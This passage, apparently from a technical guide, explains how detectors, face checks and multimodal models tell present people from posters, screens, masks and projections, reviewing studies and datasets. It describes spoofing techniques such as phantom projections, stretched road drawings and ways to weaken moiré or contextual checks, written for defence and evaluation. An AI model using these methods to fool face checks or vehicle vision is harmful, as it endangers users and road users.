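Annotators also need a rule about what evidence they may use. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) relabelled the Caltech images and let annotators watch the whole video to decide whether a person was there, although most detectors would see only single frames. That is the right choice because a label should record what was in the street, but it means some labels will be impossible to learn from the image alone.

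The same paper suggests how to find those cases. Experts also looked for pedestrians in single frames, shown in random order without the video. If people who see only the frame make the same mistake as the detector, the frame probably lacks the information; otherwise, better training could help. At a threshold that found about 95 per cent of pedestrians, the best detectors of 2015 made ten times as many errors as the experts, so most of the detectors' mistakes were avoidable.

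### What EuroCity Persons measured

Detectors of that generation mistook background for people more often than they mistook posters. In the 2016 paper, 402 false alarms from a leading detector were sorted by hand, and most were background, mainly vertical structures, leaves and traffic lights. Two years later, Braun and colleagues found that clothes, depictions and reflections were prominent among the false alarms. Different cities and labelling rules may explain part of the change, but it also fits the improvement in detectors, because a neural network learns to reject lamp posts long before it learns to reject photographs of people.

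Their analysis is dated, but its design is still instructive. They trained Faster R-CNN, then a leading detector, on daytime street images and ran it on test images from the same 31 cities. They counted detections of depictions and reflections as errors, although their labels would have let them ignore these. They then sorted the false alarms by cause at thresholds ranging from lenient (six false alarms per image) to strict (about four per thousand images). As the threshold became stricter, the share caused by badly placed or duplicate boxes around real people fell from about 60 per cent to about 40 per cent, while the share due to depictions and reflections grew.

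This happens because a stricter threshold removes the false alarms with low scores. A shadow that vaguely resembles a person gets a low score and is removed, while a sharp photograph of a person gets a high score and stays. Raising the threshold is therefore an inefficient way to deal with posters, since many real pedestrians score lower than a good poster does. The strict end of the analysis rests on only about 50 false alarms, because the collection has about 12,000 daytime test images and the rate there is four false alarms per thousand images.

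Braun and colleagues also tested what happens when annotators accept look-alikes as people. They ran an early version of another detector over the training images and added its 11,000 highest-scoring false alarms to the training labels as pedestrians, equivalent to 10 per cent of the real pedestrians. The log-average miss rate rose from 9.4 to 12.7, the largest increase from any of their changes to the labels. Adding randomly placed boxes equal to 20 per cent of the pedestrians made no difference, and even 50 per cent raised the rate only to 9.9. Errors that look like people are evidently much more harmful than random ones. The 11,000 were not all posters, and many were probably badly placed boxes around real people, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of what would happen if annotators labelled every poster figure as a person.

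In another of their experiments, switching off the special handling of ignore regions during training raised the miss rate from 9.4 to 10.9. EuroCity Persons gives depictions their own class, and its ignore regions contain people less than 20 pixels tall, groups that annotators could not separate, and doubtful cases. The result therefore does not show that ignoring posters helps.

The paper proposes training on depictions as an additional class but does not test it. The nearest evidence is from Braun and colleagues' work on cyclists and other riders. When mistaking a rider for a pedestrian counted as an error, adding a rider class to a detector trained only on pedestrians reduced its miss rate from 11.0 to 10.3. Depictions might benefit less, because a bicycle is visible inside the box around its rider, whereas the evidence that an actor is on a poster may lie outside the box around the actor.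 Braun and colleagues seem to have expected this, since they also called for networks that make more use of the whole scene.

Later work has refined the scoring of pedestrian detectors but does not deal with posters. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, trained 44 detectors of four designs and re-scored them on CityPersons. They separated false alarms near real pedestrians from "ghost" detections, which have no pedestrian nearby, because a duplicate box around a real person is less of a problem for a car than a box where there is nobody. They also separately scored nearby pedestrians, defined as clearly visible ones at least 190 pixels tall. That height corresponds to a distance of 22 metres, which a car needs to brake from 30 kilometres an hour.

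The new scores changed the ranking. A design that came last on the usual measure, with an average miss rate of 11.6, came second for nearby pedestrians when only ghosts counted as false alarms. When each detector's threshold was set to miss as few nearby pedestrians as possible, even the best of the 44 produced 0.48 ghosts per image, or about one in every two images. Feifel and colleagues have no category for depictions, so a poster detected as a pedestrian either falls in an ignore region and is not counted, or counts as a ghost alongside trees and lamp posts. Repeating their analysis with the EuroCity labels could show how many ghosts are pictures of people.

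### When recognising a picture counts as success

Outside traffic and security, engineers usually want a model to recognise a person in any medium. A photo library should find a child in both a snapshot and a painted portrait, and somebody who searches for "woman reading" may want Vermeer's painting of one.

In *Detecting People in Cubist Art*, Ginosar, Haas and colleagues (2014) used paintings to test how closely detectors resemble human vision. They trained four detectors on photographs of people and ran them on 218 Picasso paintings whose titles indicated that they showed people. Eighteen human participants drew boxes around the figures, and their combined boxes served as the correct answers. All four detectors could find up to about 80 per cent of the painted figures, but only one did so without producing many false boxes. The figures also fill most of each canvas, so a large box drawn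 at random would often have counted as a hit.

If a gallery used the same detectors to count visitors, every one of those hits would be a depicted-as-present error. None of the detectors had been trained on paintings. They recognised painted people because the features that identify a person in a photograph, such as the arrangement of a face and shoulders, also appear in paintings, even Picasso's.

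Later models learn more directly to recognize the same subject in photographs and drawings. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images from the web with their captions, and a caption usually names what a picture shows whether it is a photograph or a drawing. In 2021 OpenAI researchers reported that single units inside CLIP respond to the same subject across media. One responds to photographs of somebody in a Spider-Man costume, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to an image of the written word "spider". This is useful for search, but such a unit doesn't indicate whether a person is actually present. A system built on CLIP has to get that information from other units or from additional training.

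The two aims are compatible if the model keeps both pieces of information, as the Open Images attribute does. They conflict when a model has a single output for "person" and is trained to give both portraits and passers-by a high score.

### Asking a multimodal model who is in the room

An operator can now skip the detector and ask a multimodal model how many people are in an image. The best direct evidence about pictures of people comes from *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (Achmann-Denkler, Haim and Wolff, 2026), which compared three programs on Instagram images from the 2021 German federal election campaign. RetinaFace finds faces, Google Cloud Vision finds objects including people, and GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) is a multimodal model from OpenAI. The programs sorted 193 images from Instagram stories by whether they showed no people, one, two, or at least three.

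GPT-4o did much better overall, scoring 0.86 out of 1 on a measure that weights the four categories equally, compared with 0.58 for Google Cloud Vision and 0.48 for RetinaFace. The specialised programs often counted faces in the background or on posters.

Human annotators agreed that seven of the 193 images contained no actual people. Such images typically showed merchandise with a candidate's face on it or screenshots with a profile picture. Google Cloud Vision correctly returned "none" for four of the seven and GPT-4o for three, while RetinaFace got all seven wrong. GPT-4o made a depicted-as-present error on the other four, but with so few images its true error rate could be anywhere from about 18 to 90 per cent.

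RetinaFace's score is an artefact of the design, because the researchers used only images in which RetinaFace had already found a face. This filter probably made the images harder for the other programs too. The wording of the prompt also matters, because it asked GPT-4o how many people were "in the focus of the image", and a model could reasonably count a candidate whose face fills a campaign poster.

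Newer benchmarks are larger but test a related but different problem. *PhysCount*, the mirror-and-glass counting test by Lu and colleagues, excludes anything shown on televisions, posters, photographs or paintings. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved 3.38 per cent of PhysCount's question groups, compared with 13.36 per cent for the best model. Higher-resolution images helped little. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B improved from 5.38 to 7.37 per cent when the longest side of the image grew from 512 to 1,024 pixels, and did not improve further at 4,096.

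Changing how the questions were asked helped much more. When Lu and colleagues put all the questions about a target into one request, the same Qwen model went from 7.37 to 23.96 per cent. Some of this gain may come from hints, since the model can infer from a question about how many cats appear both directly and in the mirror that there may be duplicates. An operator can deliberately give a similar hint by asking in one request how many human figures are visible, how many are on posters or screens, and how many people are physically there. It is unknown whether this works as well for posters as for mirrors.

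*When Depth Lies* (2026) tested models on mirrors with more help, giving each one a depth map and an outline of the mirror as well as the colour image. The models were moderately good at matching a reflection to its object. Even with the mirror outlined, they struggled to count and to work out where reflected things were in the room, and their judgements of collision risk were well below human level.

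### A test for depicted people

None of these three studies isolates depicted people. A test that did so could photograph the same room four times, with and without a poster and with and without a person, and ask how many people are in it each time. The table shows the correct answers and those of three imaginary models with bad habits:

| Scene | Correct answer | Counts every figure | Always answers "one" | Discounts everybody if there is a poster |
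|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Poster only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person and poster | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The model that counts every figure and the model that always answers "one" each get two of the four scenes right. The model that discounts everybody gets three right, the best average, but it fails to report a person who is there. The tester should therefore report each scene separately. The poster-only scene gives the depicted-as-present rate. The two scenes with a person give the present-as-depicted rate, and the difference in that rate between the two scenes shows whether a poster makes the model overlook people.

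In the last scene, a model could also reach the right total by counting the poster and missing the person. Asking it where each person is would catch this. The poster should be a life-size photograph of the same person in the same clothes, so that the model can't use size or clothing to tell them apart.

Framed photographs, televisions, video calls and cardboard cut-outs each need their own scenes and error rates, for the same reason face-check laboratories report each attack species separately. Mirrors need separate scoring because the reflected person may well be in the room. The tester should ask both "how many people are in this room?" and "how many people are physically in this room?", since a model that fails only on the first may have understood the scene but misinterpreted the question.

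Human participants should answer the same questions from the same photographs, to show how many of the errors are avoidable. By the Rule of 3, showing that a system mistakes depicted people for present ones less than 1 per cent of the time would take about 300 different rooms without a mistake, not 300 photographs of one room.

A model that returns only a count has no threshold to adjust. If it counts too many posters as people, the operator can reword the question, or ask for a probability and check over many scenes how well it matches what is actually there.

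## Choosing the evidence that separates a person from a picture

Training cannot recover information that the input lacks, so engineers also have to choose what evidence to collect. They can use the surroundings, the surface of the picture, depth, movement, or sensors that record more than an ordinary camera does.

### The surroundings

Someone who holds a photograph up to a face check often leaves its edge or their own fingers in view. A detector trained on sheets of paper, phone cases and hands can find these around the face in a single image. The attacker can then move the picture closer until its edges are out of view. If the software also requires the neck and shoulders to be visible, the attacker needs a life-size print or a large monitor. According to *A Combined Feature-Based Framework for Disguise and Spoofing Detection* (2026), attackers can get round some contextual checks once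 they know how the checks work. Advertisers aren't trying to get round these checks, so what surrounds a face is more dependable evidence on a street.

There, ground contact and size fit into one calculation. On a flat road, a point Z metres away appears f × H / Z pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels and H is the camera's height. A figure's feet therefore give its distance, and the distance gives its height:

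height of figure = H × (figure's height in pixels ÷ pixels from its feet up to the horizon)

Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,500 pixels. A pedestrian 1.75 metres tall and 20 metres away is 131 pixels tall, with feet 112.5 pixels below the horizon, and the formula correctly gives 1.75 metres. A life-size picture of an actor on the side of a bus at the same distance is also 131 pixels tall. But if the actor's feet are 0.8 metres above the road, they appear only 52.5 pixels below the horizon, and the formula gives a height of 3.75 metres. Nobody is that tall, so the figure is probably a picture.

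The height calculation goes wrong on hills and when a parked car hides someone's feet. It also gives an implausibly large height for a real person standing on steps, and a plausible height for a life-size poster that reaches the pavement. An implausible height should therefore lower the probability that someone is present without ruling it out.

Some commercial systems have failed to use context at all. For *bAdvertisement* (2022), researchers projected traffic signs onto the leaves of a tree and drove towards it at about 25 kilometres an hour with a Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance camera. The device reported the signs as genuine, even though real road signs are not made of leaves.

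### Flaws in the surface

A printed or displayed face is reproduced an extra time before the camera records it. *Identification of Deep Network Generated Images Using Disparities in Color Components* (2018) explains that this recapture distorts the face's texture and frequency spectrum (the mix of coarse and fine patterns in the image).

Moiré is the most recognisable of these distortions. *Moiré Video Authentication* (2026) describes it as a large pattern that appears when two fine, repeating structures with slightly different spacing overlap. When a camera films a screen, the two structures are the screen's pixels and the sensor's pixels. If each screen pixel covers 1.05 sensor pixels, the grids go out of alignment and back every 21 sensor pixels (1.05 ÷ 0.05), which puts regular bands across the face. Software can detect these bands as a spike in the frequency spectrum that skin does not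 normally produce.

If the attacker moves the screen until each of its pixels covers 1.01 sensor pixels, the moiré bands repeat only every 101 sensor pixels and look much more like ordinary shading. *UniDemoiré* (2025) lists the lens, the sensor, the layout of the screen's pixels and the distance between them as other things that affect the pattern. The absence of moiré is therefore weak evidence that a person is present.

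Blur also removes moiré, so factories that photograph displays to find defects defocus their cameras, according to *Moiré Zero* (2025). The paper presents a neural network that removes moiré while keeping the image sharp. An attacker could use such a network to clean a recaptured picture before injecting it, but not when holding a screen up to a face check, because that moiré forms in the system's own camera. A face check should request another image when the first is blurred, since blur hides the evidence.

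Neither inks nor screens can reproduce every colour of skin. Software often measures this flaw, together with a print's dots and sheen, as texture. One older method, the local binary pattern, compares each pixel with eight points around it and records a 1 for each point that is at least as bright and a 0 for each that is darker. The eight digits give each pixel one of 256 codes, and a classifier learns how often each code occurs in skin and in pictures. Earlier researchers had mostly used brightness alone, but Boulkenafet, Komulainen and Hadid (2015) computed the codes from colour as well in *Face Anti-Spoofing Based on Color Texture Analysis*. They reported promising results even when they trained on one collection of images and tested on another. Neural networks now learn such features directly from examples.

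Texture needs only one image and no effort from the user. It fails when the camera is too poor to record the flaws, when a mask has a realistic surface, or when an attacker injects a deepfake.

Presentation attack detection (PAD) can also fail on attacks that should be easy. *Ghost Attack* used an optical illusion to blend a second person's face into the image, and reported that the result got past three PAD models. However, the study's "bona fide" faces were photographs on a laptop screen, which makes them replays. The models still passed more than 93 per cent of them as genuine according to the paper's text, or between 90 and 95 per cent according to its results table.

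This low rejection rate is better explained by the models failing to tell a screen from a live face, at least with that camera and those thresholds. The paper instead treats it as a sign that the screen images were a fair substitute for live people. The baseline was therefore an attack that already succeeded. Two of the three models accepted fewer of the blended images than of the plain replays (80 against 90 per cent, and 88 against 95), so the illusion may have made the images easier for those models to detect as attacks. Testing whether the illusion defeats PAD would require live faces and models that reject ordinary replays.

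### Depth and flatness

A face has relief and a photograph does not. Two cameras side by side can measure this through disparity, the number of pixels by which a point shifts between their images:

disparity = focal length × baseline ÷ distance

The baseline is the gap between the cameras. If a phone with a focal length of 1,500 pixels and a baseline of 1 centimetre is held 0.4 metres from someone's nose, the nose has a disparity of 1,500 × 0.01 ÷ 0.4 = 37.5 pixels. The ears, 10 centimetres further back, have a disparity of 30 pixels. This 7.5-pixel difference is easy to measure, and a flat photo held parallel to the phone gives almost none.

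A photo tilted so that one edge is 10 centimetres further away also gives a difference of 7.5 pixels, so the software can't just compare the largest and smallest disparities. But the disparity of a flat surface changes at a constant rate across the image, however much it is tilted. The software can fit a plane to the disparities and measure what is left over, which is close to zero for a flat photo and several pixels for a face. Paper bent into a curve leaves more than a flat photo does, but not in the shape of a nose. Masks and mannequins have the right shape, so this test can't tell them from real people.

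On the road, the same difference in disparity almost disappears. With the same focal length and a baseline of 20 centimetres, a point on a pedestrian 20 metres away has a disparity of 15 pixels, and a point 30 centimetres further back has a disparity of 14.8 pixels. The difference of about 0.2 pixels is probably smaller than the error in matching the two images. It falls roughly with the square of the distance, and to get back to 7.5 pixels, the carmaker would have to mount the cameras almost 7 metres apart.

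Two cameras can still help by comparing the figure with what is behind it. If a pedestrian is standing 3 metres in front of a bus, disparity drops by about 2 pixels at the outline of the body. There is no such drop around an actor pictured on the bus, so the test can detect posters. It misses free-standing pictures such as cardboard cut-outs, because disparity also drops at their edges.

### Change over time

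A single moving camera can replace two. If the phone moves sideways by 1 centimetre between frames, the calculated shift is the same 7.5 pixels. This shift is called parallax. A small turn of the head has a similar effect, because the nose moves differently from the ears. *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Facial Recognition with RGB Cameras* describes a 2005 method by Kollreider and colleagues that scores how well the movement of each part of the face fits this pattern. It detected printed photos even when the attacker bent them around a cylinder. It failed on most replayed videos, because a video of a moving head contains the right motion. Glasses could also confuse it.

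A car travels much further between frames than a phone does. Suppose a pedestrian stands 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side of the car's path, with a wall 3 metres behind them. After the car has driven 5 metres, the pedestrian has shifted about 8 pixels further across the image than the part of the wall that first appeared next to them. The two-camera difference was only 2 pixels. The shift falls to zero for a figure directly ahead, which the car would hit if it kept going. Parallax is therefore most useful for dismissing advertisements beside the road, and the car needs other evidence about anything in its path.

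Blinking is evidence that a face isn't a printed photograph. People normally blink 15 to 30 times a minute, so almost any phone can film a blink, but the system may have to wait for one. If blinks came at random, averaging 15 a minute, 37 per cent of honest users would not blink within 4 seconds, and the system would have to film for 12 seconds to see a blink from 95 per cent of them. Shorter recordings therefore cause more present-as-depicted errors. A face in a replayed video also blinks, and an attacker can cut the eyes out of a photo and blink behind the holes.

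The pulse is harder to fake with paper or silicone. Each heartbeat changes how much light the skin absorbs, and an ordinary camera can detect this change, which most people can't see. The technique, remote photoplethysmography, averages the red, green and blue values over part of the face in each frame, filters out changes too slow or too fast to be a heartbeat (often keeping 0.7 to 4 cycles a second, or 42 to 240 beats a minute) and looks for a regular rhythm. Some versions compare several parts of the face, which should share a rhythm. One from 2017 also measures the background to subtract flicker in the lighting.

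The pulse signal in face video is weak. According to *Learning Knowledge-based Prompts for Robust 3D Mask Presentation Attack Detection* (2025), lighting, recording equipment and small facial movements all add noise, so the recording often has to be longer. In *The reliability of remote photoplethysmography under low illumination and elevated heart rates*, three of four programs trained on one dataset did significantly worse on people with heart rates above 80 beats a minute, which could include a real user who has just run for a train.

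A good enough replay also reproduces the colour changes in the skin of the person in the video. *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025) showed that deepfakes that put a new face on real footage can keep the original person's pulse.

Some software that is supposed to detect a pulse probably detects something else. *Pulse or Provenance?* (Harraq, 2026) tested this on deepfakes that animate a single still photograph, so there was no real pulse to inherit. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rank a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, where 0.5 is guessing. A simple colour signal from the face scored 0.998, while a program built to extract the pulse scored 0.869. The colour signal also scored 0.998 on the background, where there is no skin.

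Adding an artificial pulse to the fakes raised the share that the models called real only from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent. But when Harraq adjusted the amount of the fastest frame-to-frame colour flicker in real videos to match the fakes, the models called 99.8 per cent of them fake. The models had evidently learned to recognise a by-product of animating a still image. The study concerns deepfake videos, not masks or prints, but its background test is easy to copy. If a PAD system's pulse check works as well on the wall behind the user as on the face, it is not measuring a pulse.

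### Asking for a response

Passive PAD judges images already taken, while active PAD asks the user to do something. The chance that a recording matches depends on the request. If the system asks for three movements in a row, each chosen at random from four, a recording of one sequence has a 1 in 64 chance of matching. An attacker who gets five tries, each with a new random sequence, succeeds about 7.6 per cent of the time. An attacker with a separate clip of each movement can play them in the right order if given enough time, so the system should also limit how long it waits for a response.

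Other systems ask the user to speak. In a method from 2007, the user reads out random digits and the software checks the lip movements. According to the survey, this method stops most replays but not a photo with the mouth cut out, and deepfakes are a serious problem for every request of this kind.

The system can also vary the light and check how the body reflects it. *Specular- and Diffuse-reflection-based Face Spoofing Detection for Mobile Devices* (2019) compares one photo taken with the flash and one without. A live eye is curved and glassy, so it shows a white spot in the flash photo only. A print or screen usually shows no spot in either. If the attacker's picture was itself taken with a flash, the spot appears in both photos. Comparing the two rejects that picture, while checking the flash photo alone would accept it. Both this test and the blink test accept someone wearing a mask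 with eye holes, because the eyes are real.

Active checks also exclude some honest users. A person who cannot turn their head or speak the digits will fail, however good the software is, unless the operator offers an alternative.

### Other sensors

Near-infrared light lies just beyond what people can see. Phone and computer screens emit very little of it, so a face on a screen looks dark or blank to a near-infrared camera, while a real face lit by an infrared lamp looks normal. Printed photographs are harder to exclude because paper reflects infrared, though ink and skin reflect it differently. Structured light projects a pattern of infrared dots onto the face and measures depth from how the dots shift. This avoids the need to match points on smooth skin between two cameras, but a well-made mask still has the right shape. Thermal cameras record heat, which a cold print or mask lacks, but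 a mask warms up when someone wears it.

Polarised light can separate reflections off the surface of the skin from light that has scattered inside it. *PARAPH* (2016) subtracts an image taken through a vertical polarising filter from one taken through a horizontal filter. Real faces were easy to tell from spoofs in the resulting image, even with a cheap, low-resolution camera and uneven lighting.

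Special sensors are better suited to a guarded door than to a service that customers use on their own phones. *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators* (2026) describes infrared and multispectral systems as powerful but too dependent on special hardware for low-cost use.

For cars, lidar works much better than two cameras at 20 metres because it measures the distance of each point directly, but fewer points land on pedestrians who are farther away. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) counted the laser points on pedestrians in KITTI, a collection of recordings from German streets. The average fell from 1,187 within 5 metres to 99 at 15 to 20 metres and 62 at 20 to 25 metres. Since lidar distances are usually accurate to a few centimetres, even 62 points should show whether a figure is flat, but not whether it is a mannequin.

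Hau and colleagues studied attackers who fire false laser returns at a car, which a poster cannot do. Their defence relies on the "shadow" behind a solid object, an empty region that the laser cannot reach. They found a shadow behind 597 of 607 real objects, including 41 of 45 pedestrians. A false object tends to have stray points inside its shadow, and the software spotted these with more than 94 per cent accuracy. Beyond about 10 metres, the lidar records so few points that an attacker could imitate an empty shadow.

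### Phantoms on the road

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla Model X towards it under cruise control. The car displayed a person on its dashboard and braked from 29 to 23 kilometres an hour. It also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but there was no body for them to detect. The researchers concluded that such cars rely on the camera when the sensors disagree, because missing a real pedestrian could be fatal. An extra sensor therefore does not prevent a system from mistaking a depicted person for one who is present if the software lets the camera overrule that sensor.

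Nassi and colleagues' defence uses only the camera. Four small neural networks check each detected road sign before the car acts on it. The context network receives the surroundings with the sign blanked out and estimates whether a sign would belong there. The surface network examines the sign itself and might detect bricks or leaves showing through. The light network checks the sign's brightness, and the depth network uses the way pixels move between frames as the car drives. A final network combines their outputs. Nassi and colleagues kept the four separate because a single network would probably rely on the easiest clue, the unusual brightness of a projection, and fail whenever an attacker matched a real sign's brightness.

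The committee caught 99.4 per cent of the phantoms without rejecting any real signs, compared with 97.6 per cent for a single network trained on the same task. When the researchers put the committee behind seven sign detectors, the average success rate of the attacks fell from about 90 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

These numbers may not carry over to pictures of people. The committee was trained on real signs filmed at night and phantoms projected onto nine surfaces, and the test images came from the same two collections. A printed poster in daylight is not unusually bright, so the light network would lose its main cue. Depth should help more with people than with signs, because real signs are flat too. The zero also doesn't rule out errors. If half of the 5,108 test images showed real signs, the Rule of 3 gives an upper limit of about 1 real sign dismissed in every 850.

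Attackers can also draw a picture that looks solid from a particular position. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, stretched images of cars so that, laid flat on the road, they would look like real cars to an approaching camera. An object of height h that appears to stand d metres from a camera of height H needs a drawing of this length:

length = d × h ÷ (H − h)

For a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, a painting on the road must be 16 metres long to look like an object 1 metre high standing 8 metres away. A child 1.2 metres tall at the same distance needs a painting 32 metres long. The required length grows without limit as the figure's height approaches the camera's, so nobody can paint a full-length adult on a flat road for a camera lower than the adult's head. The attacker would have to use a wall or leave out the head.

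The drawings fooled all four detectors that Shuvo and Hossain tested, with success rates above 90 per cent in the best conditions, though rain weakened the effect. The main tests took place in CARLA, a driving simulator, so they do not show how well a real drawing would work with tyre marks, uneven tarmac or a real camera lens. The drawings were of vehicles, and a thin human figure might work less well.

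The effect began only within 6 to 10 metres, which at 50 to 65 kilometres an hour leaves about half a second to react. A solid object on a clear road is visible from much further away, so sudden appearance is a clue that the object is painted. But a child who runs out from behind a parked van appears just as suddenly, so the car should still brake.

Lidar allows a better test. The formula for the drawing's length is the same one Hau and colleagues use for the length of a lidar shadow, so a lidar at the camera's position would receive returns from the road surface all along the drawing, exactly where a solid object would leave an empty region. Shuvo and Hossain accept that lidar or radar could check the shape but object to the cost, calibration and computing they require.

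### Comparing and combining the evidence

| Evidence | Added equipment | Working distance | User effort | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | None | Any, if the scene is in view | None | Life-size pictures, people on steps, hidden feet |
| Surface flaws | None | Close | None | Good prints and screens, realistic masks, blur, injection |
| Depth from two cameras | Second camera | About a metre for a face; further for a gap behind the figure | None | Masks, mannequins, cut-outs |
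| Parallax | None | Close for a face; tens of metres from a moving car | A small movement | Replayed video, figures directly ahead of a car |
| Blinking | None | Close | Several seconds | Replayed video, photos with the eyes cut out |
| Pulse | None | Close | Several seconds, keeping still | Good replays, poor light, fast heart rates |
| Requested movement | None | Close | Highest | Live deepfakes, users who cannot comply |
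| Near-infrared and structured light | Special camera, lamp or projector | Usually within arm's length | None | Some prints (near-infrared), shaped masks (structured light) |
| Thermal | Expensive camera | Usually close | None | Masks warmed by the wearer |
| Lidar | Expensive sensor | Tens of metres, with fewer points further away | None | Mannequins, mirrors, false laser returns |

No row is free of failures, so most serious systems combine several kinds of evidence. This helps most when the checks fail on different things. The survey gives an example by Li and colleagues from 2016, who first used the pulse to reject photos and masks and then used texture to reject replayed videos. The following rates are invented, but they follow the pattern in the survey:

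| Who is at the camera | Passes the pulse check | Passes the texture check | Passes both, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker with a realistic mask | 5 per cent | 60 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Attacker with a good replay | 90 per cent | 5 per cent | 4.5 per cent |
| Honest user | 97 per cent | 98 per cent | 95.1 per cent |

Alone, the pulse check would have an APCER of 90 per cent for its worst species, and the texture check would have one of 60 per cent. Using both lowers the worst-case APCER to 4.5 per cent if their errors are independent. Even if they are not, no more than 5 per cent of either attack can get through, because each attack must pass the check that is stricter against it. Using both also rejects almost 5 per cent of honest users, more than either check would alone.

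Two checks of the same kind give much less protection. Suppose two texture models each accept 10 per cent of good replays. If their errors were independent, only 1 per cent would pass both. But models that learned from similar images will often be fooled by the same screen, so the rate could stay near 10 per cent. Multiplying the separate rates can make a system look ten times safer than it is, so a team should measure the combined error on each species.

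The rule for combining the checks depends on which error is worse. A lock should accept a face only if it passes every check, but a car should ignore a figure only if every check classifies it as a picture. Suppose a car has two checks, each of which recognises 90 per cent of posters and mistakes 2 per cent of pedestrians for pictures. If the car ignores any figure that either check classifies as a picture, it ignores 99 per cent of posters but also almost 4 per cent of pedestrians. If both checks must agree, it ignores 0.04 per cent of pedestrians but still reacts to 19 per cent of posters. The 0.04 per cent assumes that the checks err independently. Fog degrades both at once and could raise it to nearly 2 per cent.

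## Training or adapting a face model, and checking it on cameras it has not seen

Most teams now train a neural network on thousands of genuine and attack images instead of choosing each piece of evidence by hand. The network learns whatever separates the two groups, which may not be the difference between a person and a picture. If every attack in the training images came from one old phone screen, the network can score perfectly by recognising that screen. Testing it on other images from the same collection will not expose the shortcut, because the screen appears in those images too. Researchers therefore also run cross-dataset tests, which use images from a different collection, with other cameras and attack objects.

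### Four small collections of faces

Much of the published evidence rests on four collections of short videos.

| Collection | People | Clips | Cameras | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU-MFSD | 35 | 280 | A laptop and an Android phone | Large colour prints, replays on a phone and a tablet |
| CASIA-FASD | 50 | 600 | Three levels of image quality | Bent photos, cut photos, replayed videos |
| Replay-Attack | 50 | 1,300 | One laptop webcam, 320 × 240 pixels | A4 prints, photos and videos on a phone and a tablet |
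| OULU-NPU | 55 | 4,950 | The front cameras of six phones | Prints from two printers, replays on two displays |

*Replay-Attack*, a dataset that the Swiss research institute Idiap published in 2012, is very uniform. Everyone sat in front of the same model of laptop, either with the office lights on and a plain background or with the lights off, the blinds up and a busier background. The attackers showed the webcam a colour print, an iPhone 3GS or a first-generation iPad, either by hand or on a stand.

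The University of Oulu's *OULU-NPU* has much more variety, with six phones and three sessions that differ in lighting and background. The paper that introduced it says that the standard tests for earlier collections did not encourage checking how a method copes with new conditions. The tests for *OULU-NPU* are designed so that a team can keep a phone, a printer or a setting out of the training data.

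The other two databases are smaller. NIST's *CASIA Anti-Spoofing Database* lists twelve clips for each person, three genuine and nine fake. Its bent and cut photographs can have creases and holes that a flat screen does not. NIST's *MSU Mobile Face Spoofing Database (MFSD)* describes the MSU clips as simulating phone unlocking, although Idiap's *MSU Mobile Face Presentation Attack Database* records that some were filmed with a laptop.

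These collections contain less independent evidence than you would expect from their image counts. Researchers typically take about 20 frames from each clip, so the 1,600 genuine images in the Replay-Attack test set come from 80 clips of 20 people. A model that consistently mistakes one of them for a picture has a BPCER of 5 per cent from that person alone. None of the four collections includes masks, so good results on them don't show that a model can detect masks.

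### Training methods

The simplest method is a live-or-attack classifier. Software finds the face, crops it and scales it to a standard size, often 224 by 224 pixels. A network turns the crop into a list of numbers, h, and a final layer converts the list into a score:

z = w · h + b

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The training software adjusts the weights w and the offset b, and usually the rest of the network too, so that p is close to 1 for genuine faces and close to 0 for attacks. The loss is −ln of the probability given to the correct answer. The collections contain three to five times as many attack images as genuine ones, so a network could lower its loss by favouring "attack". To prevent this, Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, sampled both kinds equally often.

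A classifier trained with one label per image can rely on a single cue, such as the edge of the paper in a corner, and make no use of the face. Pixel-wise supervision prevents this by training the network to output a grid of predictions, one for each part of the image. The target for every cell is 1 for a genuine face and 0 for an attack.

Suppose the grid has 100 cells and the paper's edge crosses 10 of them. A network that gives a 99 per cent probability of attack in those 10 cells and 50 per cent in the other 90 has an average loss of about 0.62. If it made a single prediction for the whole image at 99 per cent, its loss would be 0.01. To reduce the average loss further, it has to detect signs of printing all over the face. DeepPixBiS, a 2019 design, uses this kind of per-cell loss. Some cell labels are wrong, however. When an attacker blinks through holes in a photograph, the eyes are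 real, but their cells are still labelled 0, for attack.

Depth supervision trains the network to output a depth map instead of a grid of ones and zeros. The target map has the relief of a face for a genuine image and is flat for an attack. The network still receives one ordinary image, so it cannot measure depth as two cameras can. It learns to output a flat map when the image shows signs of paper or a screen. A flat target would be wrong for a three-dimensional mask.

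Domain generalisation addresses the difference between collections directly. In the adversarial version, a second network tries to work out which collection an image came from, using only the list of numbers h. The training software rewards the main network for separating faces from attacks and for making the second network fail:

total loss = loss on live or attack − λ × loss on guessing the collection

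The weight λ sets how much the collection-guessing part counts. If the training works, h no longer carries the look of any one camera. Another version, meta-learning, repeatedly treats one of the training collections as new and favours changes that also help there. Both need several labelled collections. The usual test is leave-one-dataset-out, in which researchers train the model on three of the four collections and test it on the fourth, repeating this with each collection held out in turn. A related method, domain adaptation, also uses images from the new camera during training, so a good result with it does not show how the model would do on a camera that nobody has collected images from.

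The newer methods start from a general-purpose model. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures with captions, whereas these four collections together offer about 38,000 training images. FLIP, from 2023, adapts CLIP and keeps its link to language. One way to use that link is to compare the face with sentences describing a live face and a fake one, and to convert the similarities s into a probability:

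p = e^(s_live ÷ τ) ÷ (e^(s_live ÷ τ) + e^(s_fake ÷ τ))

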